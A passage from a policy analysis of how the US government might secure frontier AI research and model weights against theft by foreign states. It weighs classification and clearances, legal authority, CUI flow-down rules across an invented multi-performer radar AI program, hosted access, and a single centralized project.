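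When an analyst uses a finished model on a classified network, the secrets are the analyst's questions, the documents the model reads, and its answers. The rules for classified systems protect these, but they don't protect the model's weights on the developer's commercial servers.

Training a model on classified data raises a different problem, because the secrets may end up in the weights. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI do such training, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarized an MIT Technology Review article. A copy of the model would be trained in an accredited data center on material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. Officials planned to try the method first on unclassified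 data, such as commercial satellite images.

Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that such a model could reveal information such as an agent's name to military users without the right clearance, according to a Greek summary of the same article (myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*). Need-to-know applies to individual documents, but training blends them together. The safe solution would be to restrict the model to people allowed to read all its training data, which would exclude many of the people it was meant to help.

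Neither arrangement makes the developer's own research secret. To protect that research, the government would have to classify the training methods and the weights, even if the company had never handled a government document.

### The case for classifying the research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he called AI companies' security "probably worse than a random defense contractor making bolts." Such contractors have a poor security record, so the comparison is harsher than he may have realized. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the companies' most important secrets, with basically no background checks.

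A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even if AI companies made an all-out effort on their own, China could probably still steal the model weights if that were its top priority, and that getting the probability below 10% would take something close to a government project. Aschenbrenner wanted data centers with no outside connection for training and running models. Researchers would hold clearances, work in secure rooms and accept constant monitoring, and nobody could run code without other people's approval.

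He predicted that the government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. In *The Project*, a later essay in the series, he suggested that the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and that a core team of a few hundred researchers might work at a secure site.

Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, came to similar conclusions after a year of work and more than 100 interviews. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) wrote that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. They wanted the government to clear everyone on a national AI project. Most officials and specialists they spoke to doubted that the government could run the research itself, so Harris and Harris proposed that companies do the work while a department, probably Energy, supervised security.

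Most of their sources are anonymous, and the claim that every company is penetrated is impossible to check. But their case doesn't depend on that claim, because RAND also concluded in 2024 that no company could yet stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

The NISP would add protections that companies can't easily provide themselves, such as government investigators, counterintelligence agents and the threat of prison for leaking. It would also block some simple thefts. Aschenbrenner cites a Google engineer who allegedly copied AI code into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. He couldn't have uploaded them from a computer with no outside connection.

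### What the NISP would demand of an AI developer

An AI developer would need an agency to sponsor it, and DCSA would then check it for foreign ownership, control or influence. A developer that raises money from many investors and buys chips and computing power around the world might need months to list its agreements with foreign persons. A foreign investor with a say over a board seat might have to give its voting rights to a proxy. That might not bother a passive fund, but it would bother an investor that had paid billions partly for influence. The developer would also have to report significant changes within 30 days, and frequent fundraising would make such changes frequent.

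Staffing would be a bigger problem, because clearances normally go only to US citizens. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the world's best AI researchers come from abroad, and one interviewee told them that a "pretty high portion" of the companies' employees were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris propose a large expansion of Limited Access Authorization, which helps national laboratories hire foreigners.

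Chinese officials reportedly put pressure on researchers, including some US citizens, through relatives in China. If so, citizenship is a poor filter, because it would exclude many foreigners whom nobody is pressuring and admit some citizens who are vulnerable.

Even for citizens, initial Top Secret clearances mostly took 240 to 290 days in 2025, so a company that hired 20 researchers a month would have about 160 to 190 of them waiting at any time. In about the time a clearance takes, better methods have tended to halve the computing power needed for a given result. Harris and Harris's sources called the process too slow and not very thorough, since investigators make little use of public online information and can miss a criminal record from another county. More thorough investigations could take even longer.

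DCSA would also have to approve the computers. Its reviews already take about two months, though the usual contractor system is far smaller than a cluster for training a leading model. Developers also change the software on their clusters constantly. Many parts in American data centers come from China, and Harris and Harris estimate that it would take years to make them in the United States. Intelligence specialists told them that links between data centers in different states would be too vulnerable, even over dedicated cables. If that is right, a classified training run would have to take place at a single huge site. Everyone they asked agreed that the site couldn't be secret because its energy use would reveal it.

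Remote work on anything classified would end. Staff would work in something like a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure room or building with thick walls, guards and disconnected computers, where phones and even fitness trackers are banned. An AI project would probably need more, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Contractors already complain that approval for ordinary secure rooms takes a year or more. Harris and Harris would build new sites far from cities to make eavesdropping harder, and they expect many top researchers to see the work as a calling and move there. That may be true of the most committed, but it is untested.

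The cleared contractor system would be hardest to reconcile with selling products. A company couldn't run classified weights on ordinary servers for the public, but it sells access to its models to pay for the next one. Aschenbrenner compares this to Boeing, which built long-range bombers for the Air Force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. The comparison works for know-how but less well for weights, because an airliner is a different machine from a bomber, while a public chatbot can run on the same weights as the secret model.

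Aschenbrenner would have civilian products wait until the most dangerous period is over. Harris and Harris would let investors profit from models that the project decides it can sell securely, partly because the government can't easily replace their money. The big cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. Letting investors profit from these sales would give the people who make declassification decisions a strong financial reason to approve releases.

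### The case against

Aschenbrenner accepts that security measures slow research, as do Harris and Harris. Aschenbrenner argues that the US would be better off working at 90% of its current speed and keeping its secrets than working at full speed and having everything stolen. That comparison assumes rivals steal everything now and would steal nothing once security was tightened. The realistic question is whether secrecy would slow rivals more than it slows American companies, and neither side has good numbers on this.

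The 10% is also an illustration, and the true figure could be much higher. One official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes at home with a commercial AI model takes four hours on government systems. The official was comparing office tasks, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, was new and unclassified. But the official was complaining about missing features, such as AI agents and access from other software, and a disconnected research network would also lack many conveniences.

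Secrecy also doesn't stop foreign researchers from finding the same methods themselves. Aschenbrenner's best counterexample comes from 1940, when Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, had no published result to correct them, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Secrecy clearly helped, but only because the Germans made a mistake and didn't catch it. AI companies can test a promising method in many small experiments, so a similar error is less likely to last. Fermi also kept his result secret at colleagues' request, before any government project was classifying such work.

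Some researchers would refuse to work under these rules, and others would be excluded by them. Existing rules meant to protect federally funded research from foreign governments already exclude talented researchers with global connections, according to FAS's *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*. Those rules are much less strict than clearance requirements. The researchers they drive away can take their knowledge to a foreign competitor, so a strict system could cause some of the knowledge loss it is meant to prevent.

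Classification would also reduce outside scrutiny. Semafor reported that the White House has asked leading developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, and doesn't plan to publish details of how it judges their cybersecurity risks. AI safety advocates objected. If the research were classified too, outsiders couldn't examine the models or repeat the experiments, and an employee who went public with a safety concern could face prosecution. The government might learn more than it does now, though. Harris and Harris, who heard repeatedly that some companies filter what they tell officials, want researchers to have a direct channel to the government.

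Another objection, from *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that treating AI as a national security contest helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes. China would probably notice a giant guarded site and respond. Harris and Harris expect this too, but they argue that rivals will react to private American research anyway.

### Clearing only part of the work

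The government could clear fewer people and places, and would have to decide what to leave unprotected.

| Design | Who needs a clearance | What it protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model on a classified network | Staff with access to that network | The government's questions and documents | The developer's weights and methods |
| Clearing those who touch the weights | Perhaps a few dozen engineers, plus data center staff | Weights | Methods |
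| Small cleared core with unclassified partners | A few hundred researchers | The core's weights and methods | Whatever the partners know |
| Clearing the whole developer | Thousands of employees | Weights and methods | Little, if everyone follows the rules |

The easiest option would be to clear only the people who handle the model weights. RAND's scheme would let only 20 people copy them. Foreign researchers could keep querying the model, and the company could leave most of its staff and offices unchanged. However, the servers that run the model for the public also hold the weights, so the government would have to secure commercial data centers or accept a weak point. This approach would also not protect methods that a researcher can explain in a ten-minute conversation.

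Keeping key details within a small core of people would protect some methods. Aschenbrenner thinks that probably only dozens of people at a company need them for a given breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea. Universities and start-ups could publish their work as usual, and the core could use it without revealing which ideas it had adopted or how it had combined them. But these partners wouldn't learn which of their ideas had worked, so they couldn't build on the results. The Pentagon's plan for training on classified data is similarly one-way, since a commercial model goes into a classified setting and the trained version stays there.

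DCSA would also find a few sites easier to inspect than many. It already completes far fewer reviews than required, and clearing many new AI companies would leave fewer inspectors for existing contractors.

Private measures may be enough to protect some methods. Aschenbrenner himself points to trading firms that keep their edge secret even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He thinks companies could probably defend themselves against ordinary commercial espionage this way, but not against an all-out effort by a foreign state.

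### Legal authority

If a company agrees, the government can bring its AI research under the NISP without a new law by signing a classified contract for the work. But a company that needs the government's permission to do its main work loses bargaining power, as the dispute with Anthropic shows. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the dispute also drew public attention to the question of when a government would decide that an AI company is too important to stay private.

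Classifying a company's work against its will would be much harder. The 2009 executive order on ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, and a method that a company developed with its own money normally meets none of these conditions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, found no standing authority to classify AI research, and they expect courts to require clear approval from Congress for such a major step. Their legal doubts carry extra weight because they consider research classification a sound policy.

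Nuclear weapons information is the major exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory or a student's notebook, a doctrine called "born secret." Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may violate the Act, even if it assembled the answer from public sources. If users could extract such information from a published model, its weights might also count as secret. A company that keeps its weights private and filters the answers would be in a better legal position. The Act wouldn't cover a general training method, but Mark and Scher see the Act as a precedent Congress could follow for AI.

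The First Amendment would still be an obstacle. Courts presume that the government is acting unlawfully when it stops someone from publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." It met a similar test in 1979, when a federal court stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine. Mark and Scher doubt that judges would accept a similar ban on AI research without hard evidence of the harm. The ban would be hardest to defend if it applied to a university group that had found the method on its own and never signed a nondisclosure agreement.

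They also think that the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not weights, because weights are instructions for a machine and don't express ideas to people. This is a problem for supporters of classification, because algorithms are where secrecy rules are most needed.

A company might also demand compensation. According to Lawfare, xAI has argued that a California law requiring disclosures about its AI violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets without payment. A federal court refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that the required disclosures threatened any secrets, and the company appealed. A developer could show a loss much more easily if the government had classified its main product.

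## Flow-down rules applied to a program with many AI performers

Suppose a Pentagon research agency wants an AI model that interprets radar recordings, along with better methods for training such models. A leading AI company will adapt one of its commercial models on servers it rents from a cloud provider. One university will develop training methods, and another will test the model on recordings from military radars. A start-up with 15 employees will build software that measures how often the model is wrong and pay a data-labeling vendor to mark what each recording shows.

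The program is invented, and a real agency might choose other agreements. With the ones below, the rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) would bind some performers and miss others:

| Performer | Agreement | Do the defense clauses apply? | Covered information | Who checks | Who learns of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Contract with the agency | Automatically | Recordings, probably the adapted model | The company itself | The Pentagon |
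| Cloud provider | Rental to the AI company | Through the company's duties | Recordings on its servers | FedRAMP or the AI company | The Pentagon |
| University A (methods) | Grant | Only if the agency adds them | Normally none | Nobody | Whoever the grant names |
| University B (testing) | Subcontract from the AI company | Automatically | Recordings and some test results | The university itself | The Pentagon; the company gets a report number |
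| Start-up | Other transaction agreement | Only if negotiated | Whatever the agreement lists | Whoever the agreement names | Whoever the agreement names |
| Labeling vendor | Subcontract from the start-up | Only if the start-up's agreement requires it | Recordings, if the terms reach it | Probably nobody | Perhaps the start-up |

The "who checks" column reflects the suspension of outside assessments. Government assessors could still pick the company or University B for an inspection.

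### The AI company and the cloud provider

The company has an ordinary contract, so the DFARS 7012 clause applies to it and covers the military recordings. It is less clear whether the clause covers the adapted model. The clause's text, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), lists data sets and source code among its examples of technical information but doesn't mention model weights. Weights that the company adjusted under the contract for a military purpose would probably be covered if the Pentagon restricted their distribution.

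The original weights almost certainly wouldn't be CUI, because the company trained that model with its own money for its own customers. The federal definition excludes such information, and five university associations quoted the exclusion in the American Council on Education's *Comments of ACE, AAU, APLU, COGR, and EDUCAUSE* (2024) to argue that their security logs weren't CUI.

Here the flow-down rules don't fully protect the most valuable thing in the program, the model's weights. Adapting a model usually changes its weights only slightly, so the company would have to protect the radar version under 110 requirements but could keep a nearly identical file on its commercial servers with whatever security it chose. If a thief copied the commercial file, the clause wouldn't require the company to report it. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act should close this gap, but only after the Pentagon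 writes the rules.

The AI company must ensure that the cloud provider meets the FedRAMP Moderate baseline and follows the clause's reporting terms. If the agency itself rented the servers for everyone to use, a separate Pentagon clause on cloud computing could apply instead. Contractors have to decide for themselves whether a service counts as cloud computing, and The Cyber AB complains that they get too little guidance. A firm that manages the company's servers remotely might fall under different rules from the firm that owns them.

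If hackers reach the recordings, the company must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours. The clause doesn't require it to tell the other performers. The Pentagon may share what it learns with outside organizations whose missions the information could affect, but it doesn't have to. University B could therefore keep exchanging files with a hacked company for weeks.

### The two universities

The 7012 clause goes into contracts, so University A's grant does not include it. The agency could still add security terms, but it would have little reason to if it considered the work fundamental research. In August 2025 the Pentagon's Basic Research Office told officials to decide before the award whether research is fundamental and to reassess that decision only rarely, according to EDUCAUSE's *DFARS Changes to Integrate CMMC Requirements Effective November 10* (2025). The office also warned them against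 reviewing the publications of universities whose work they had formally designated as fundamental.

This protects open science, but it also means that nobody is responsible for noticing when a result turns out to be unusually valuable. Suppose University A finds a way to train models with half the computing power. The method isn't specific to radar or any other military use, so it probably wouldn't count as controlled technical information, and the university could publish it without breaking a rule. That is the right outcome if the agency wanted the method open, but an agency that wanted to keep it from foreign rivals should have chosen a different agreement at the start.

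The Pentagon twice declined university associations' requests for a framework explaining when fundamental research data becomes CUI. In its 2024 program rule, it instead told researchers to "work closely with Government Program Managers," according to EDUCAUSE's *CMMC Program Rule Finalized* (2024). That may be enough for one professor and one program manager who talk often, but it is a weak safeguard in a program where several groups produce results every week.

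University B's subcontract involves CUI, so the AI company must pass the clause down to the university. The university would assess its own network, and the company would have to ask it for the result.

University B could easily mishandle its own findings. A graduate student might write a page describing which radars the model misreads, and that page could be more sensitive than the recordings. The clause would cover the page even if nobody had marked it, but the student may not know this and may email it to a colleague at University A, which has no duty to protect the page or report its loss.

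### The start-up and the labeling vendor

The start-up's agreement contains only what it and the agency negotiate. A January 2025 Pentagon memo on choosing CMMC Levels also addresses grants and other agreements outside the federal procurement rules, according to Inside Government Contracts' *How Will DoW Determine Which Level of CMMC Applies to My Agreement* (2025). But agencies use these agreements largely to attract companies that dislike the standard rules, so both sides have a reason to keep the security terms short.

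If the agreement doesn't require the start-up to pass security terms on to its vendor, the start-up can send the vendor military recordings under an ordinary commercial contract. The vendor may employ many temporary workers, perhaps in several countries, who see the recordings all day. It is the performer least likely to think of itself as a defense contractor, and possibly no one in the government knows its name.

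If the Energy Department ran the program, the Pentagon's clauses wouldn't apply to anyone. The proposed government-wide CUI rule would require breach reports within 72 hours, according to EDUCAUSE. It adopts the third revision of NIST SP 800-171, but the Pentagon still enforces the second, so a university with subcontracts from both departments might have to satisfy both. Under the proposal, a contractor would be responsible for unmarked CUI only if there were clear evidence that it was CUI.

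### Supporters, critics and a third proposal

Most of the people who argue about these rules have aircraft parts in mind and don't mention AI, but their arguments largely carry over.

The Cyber AB argues for binding terms that someone verifies, because the Pentagon can't stop buying from industry and can't let its suppliers be careless with CUI. A term that passes down the chain sets the same minimum for every supplier that handles the same kind of information, whatever its size. It also creates liability, which reached Swiss Automation even though the machining business never billed the Pentagon.

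In its comments on the draft procurement rule, the Coalition for Government Procurement (2024), which represents contractors, wanted the requirements for each supplier to be proportionate to its risks and complained that the draft gave primes little guidance on how to verify a subcontractor's security. Associated Builders and Contractors (2024), a construction trade group, pointed out that contractors face "nation states and their proxies" with ample resources. The Navy's 2019 review had already rejected self-reporting.

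A third group would reduce the number of organizations that hold sensitive files. Lyndon Lattie and Dave Dimlich's proposal for shared secure environments would do this. Snodgrass (2026), in *CMMC Update*, a newsletter for contractors, asked the Pentagon to press primes to stop sending CUI to suppliers that don't need it, arguing that this would "instantly" reduce the number of firms that must meet the standard. RAND's ideas for using model weights without copying them follow the same logic.

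### Coverage

In the radar program, the defense clauses automatically cover the AI company, its cloud provider and University B. They miss the other three performers, one of which holds military recordings and another of which may pass them on.

The agency could fix most of this itself by writing the same security terms into the contract, the grant and the other transaction agreement, and requiring the signers to pass them on. It signs directly with three of the performers, and the rest are only one step down, so it can name every organization in the program. An AI program has far fewer tiers than the F-35's supply chain, which makes flow-down easier to apply and less necessary.

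Flow-down works less well for exchanges between performers that have no contract with each other. When a prime sends a drawing to a subcontractor, the subcontract contains the clauses that protect it. In the radar program, University A might send code to the start-up, which might send test results to University B. No subcontract connects them, so no clause passes between them. The agency would need a data-sharing agreement that every performer signs, with a list of what each may receive. It would also need someone to update the list, since researchers will want to share things that nobody foresaw.

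Such terms would also have to cover more than CUI. Extending the 7012 clause unchanged to every performer would still leave out the original weights and University A's methods, because neither is CUI. The agency would have to name in the agreements the assets it wanted protected. The AI company might accept such terms for the adapted model but refuse them for the original, which it sells to thousands of other customers.

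### Verification

The false scores at MORSECORP and LOGZONE are good evidence against letting performers vouch for themselves. The Cyber AB's objection to government inspection, that it can't cover the whole industry, has little force for six performers, or even thirty. If inspecting an AI performer cost ten times the $13,000 a year that the government spends on each cleared facility, inspecting all six would cost less than $800,000 a year, which a program that trains leading models could easily afford.

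Deciding what the inspectors would look for is harder. CASC (2026), a coalition of research computing groups at 112 universities and national laboratories, told the Pentagon that NIST SP 800-171 is written for an office with desktops and laptops. Research computing runs mostly on clusters, large groups of connected servers that many people share. CASC's members found that assessors gave "widely varying guidance" on how the requirements apply to clusters, so a university could satisfy one assessor and fail with the next. Members also had a reason to build generic systems that assessors would recognize, even if something newer suited the research better.

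CASC represents the organizations that would have to comply, and it gives no figures. But its claim that assessors disagree about clusters is easy to believe, because government assessors and auditors have disagreed even about when to disable an unused account. AI companies train models on clusters too, and an assessor who knows only office systems could certify a company's email system and miss a program that copies model weights from one server to another. In 2024, the university associations had suggested requiring lead assessors to have experience in the industry they assess, which would partly address the problem.

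Self-assessment has a particular weakness at universities because one official must affirm that the institution meets the requirements, but universities leave much of their computing to individual schools, and professors run their own laboratories. University B's official might sign in good faith for a laboratory whose computers the central IT office has never seen, whereas an inspector would have to visit the laboratory.

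### Adequacy against a state

A common minimum won't stop a leading state's best hackers, as critics say, and the Pentagon doesn't claim it will. An overview from the DoD's chief information officer describes only Level 3 as adding protection against advanced persistent threats, and only for select programs. The Pentagon has now suspended that level, which RAND thought was too weak against state attackers anyway.

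The minimum standard would still help the weaker performers in the radar program. The intruder in Australia exploited an old flaw and a shared password, and a start-up with 15 employees could easily have both. The Navy case is less reassuring, though nobody has published whether that company met the standard.

A break-in can also do more damage in an AI program than in a weapons program. A forge with one drawing holds a small piece of an aircraft, so a thief who breaks in gets only that piece. If the AI company sends the adapted weights to University B, the university holds the whole model, and a common minimum would leave the model with only the protection that the university can afford.

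Raising every performer's minimum to the level the weights need would be a mistake, because University A doesn't need a guarded building to write a paper it plans to publish, and the start-up couldn't pay for one. A better rule would tie each performer's requirements to what it holds and forbid the weaker performers to hold the weights. CMMC's levels match requirements to holdings only crudely, and they don't include the prohibition.

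### Cost and speed

The Small Business Administration's highest cost estimate for a small firm that needs outside certification is $593,800, or nearly $40,000 for each of the start-up's 15 employees. The start-up may have a few million dollars of investors' money and no other defense customers. It could reasonably decline to join the program, and the agency would lose any work that only the start-up could do.

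Universities have larger budgets, but defense work is usually a small part of what they do. CASC says the cost of an outside assessment is disproportionate to the average award. The Pentagon estimates that a larger organization would pay about $112,000, which is more than a quarter of a $400,000 subcontract. That share is closer to a worst case, because a university could spread the cost over several projects that use the same secure system. Smaller universities with a single project would face a similar share, and CASC says more and more of their researchers handle controlled data without the money or staff to protect it.

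The main burden universities describe is building separate systems, not the assessment. They often build an isolated enclave to keep CUI away from the rest of the campus. CASC says they also have to duplicate the systems that handle logins and security logs, even when those systems hold no CUI, because they help protect the systems that do. It argues that the copies may be less secure than the originals, because a second login system for a few researchers gets minimal money and attention, and staff who watch two systems find it harder to follow one person's activity across both.

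The isolation also slows researchers down. NIST SP 800-171 prohibits split tunneling, a setting that lets a computer connect to a protected network and an outside one at the same time. A researcher inside the enclave therefore can't also reach the university's cluster, an outside database or a collaborator's system, and has to break one task into several. The ban closes a path that an intruder could take from the open network to the protected one, so CASC goes too far in seeing no gain in security. But the delays would be worse in AI research, where most of the work happens on a cluster.

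Outside assessors are also scarce, which raises prices, according to the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026). The Cyber AB, however, expects enough assessors by the end of 2028. Six AI performers wouldn't strain the overall supply, but they would compete for the few assessors who understand clusters.

Universities support some of CMMC's measures. CASC and The Cyber AB disagree about much of the program, but both list multifactor authentication, limits on what each user can reach and prompt repair of software flaws among the most useful measures. Both also complain about paperwork, and EDUCAUSE (2026) told the task force that paperwork diverts money from security to compliance. An agency could require every performer, including University A, to take those few measures and reserve the full standard for performers with sensitive files. That would cost much less than certifying everyone.

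### Access without copies

Hosted access would keep the radar program's recordings and adapted model in one secure environment on approved servers. University B's researchers would log in, run their tests there and take out only the results. The start-up would install its testing software in the same environment, and the vendor's workers would label recordings on a screen without being able to download them. University A could stay outside the environment and keep publishing.

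This would fix several of the breaks at once. The start-up and the vendor would never hold the files, so they could hardly lose them, and the agency wouldn't have to rely on their security plans. The agency would still need an agreement with each of them about logins, screens and what people may write down, but those terms are shorter than 110 requirements. The environment's operator would see who had opened what, so the agency would learn of a suspicious login directly instead of waiting for a start-up to notice and report it.

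Small defense suppliers already use something similar. PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage, says that more than 3,000 small and medium contractors protect their CUI with its service and that over 100 of them have perfect assessment scores. These figures are self-reported, and the customers with perfect scores may have been the best prepared to begin with. They suggest that small firms will use a shared service if someone offers one, but email and file storage are much simpler than a place to train and test AI models.

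Universities have found that researchers dislike enclaves that cut them off from their computing power and data. A program's shared environment would therefore need a cluster, the usual research software and a quick way to bring in outside code. If approval for a new software package took two weeks, people would start to work elsewhere, perhaps on a laptop with an unapproved copy of the data, and the agency would lose much of the security it was paying for.

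Hosted access can't protect training methods that researchers remember. It also doesn't remove the risk from stolen logins, so the start-up would still need the basic measures. Because the weights would be stored on the cloud provider's servers, the agency would also have to guard against the provider's staff.

### One central project

An agency could go further and replace the six performers with a single organization. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, examines this choice on a much larger scale. It considers whether Western countries should combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Forethought calls the analysis a rough note and is tentative about its conclusions.

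Forethought begins its discussion of security with the advantages of a single project. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would have more money for security than any one of several smaller projects, and its closeness to the government would probably give it access to the best official protection.

It then gives reasons the advantage might be smaller than it looks. A single project would be a more tempting target, so foreign states might attack it harder and earlier, before its defenses were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, and a large enough project could have more of both than the separate projects combined. The government could also provide strong security to several projects, or require it of them, and companies might comply because so much money is at stake.

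Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that the motive to steal them would be stronger, and it can't tell which effect would be larger. It expects centralization to protect weights better against less capable thieves than against China. Fewer groups would be able to break in, but China is among the most capable and would have more reason to try. The F-35 intruders couldn't reach files on disconnected computers, which fits the conclusion that a single project's weights would be harder to steal.

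Many defense contractors ignored the Pentagon's security requirement for years, which makes it less plausible that the government could secure several projects simply by requiring strong security. This approach is more plausible for a handful of AI developers, provided somebody inspects them.

The number of projects matters less than whether they hold the same things. If three companies develop separate models, a thief who breaks into the weakest gets one model and perhaps some shared methods. When six performers hold copies of one model, breaking into the weakest is enough to steal it. The radar program with copies has this problem. A shared environment would remove it without merging the performers, but it would also put the recordings, the adapted model and everyone's test results in one place, where a single successful break-in could take all of them. The operator could reduce that loss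 by separating the projects inside the environment and deleting old data.

Forethought's best guess is that a single AGI project would do more harm than good, because it would have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. These concerns have little to do with theft. Forethought suggests that many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, but it worries that such arrangements would depend on policy that leaders could reverse.

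A smaller version of this problem would arise in the radar program. If the AI company ran the shared environment, it could see the start-up's testing software and decide how much access University B got, even for tests that made the company's model look bad. The agency could write access rights into the agreements or have a national laboratory run the environment. In the second case, the laboratory would hold a copy of the company's adapted weights, and the company would presumably want to inspect the laboratory's security first.
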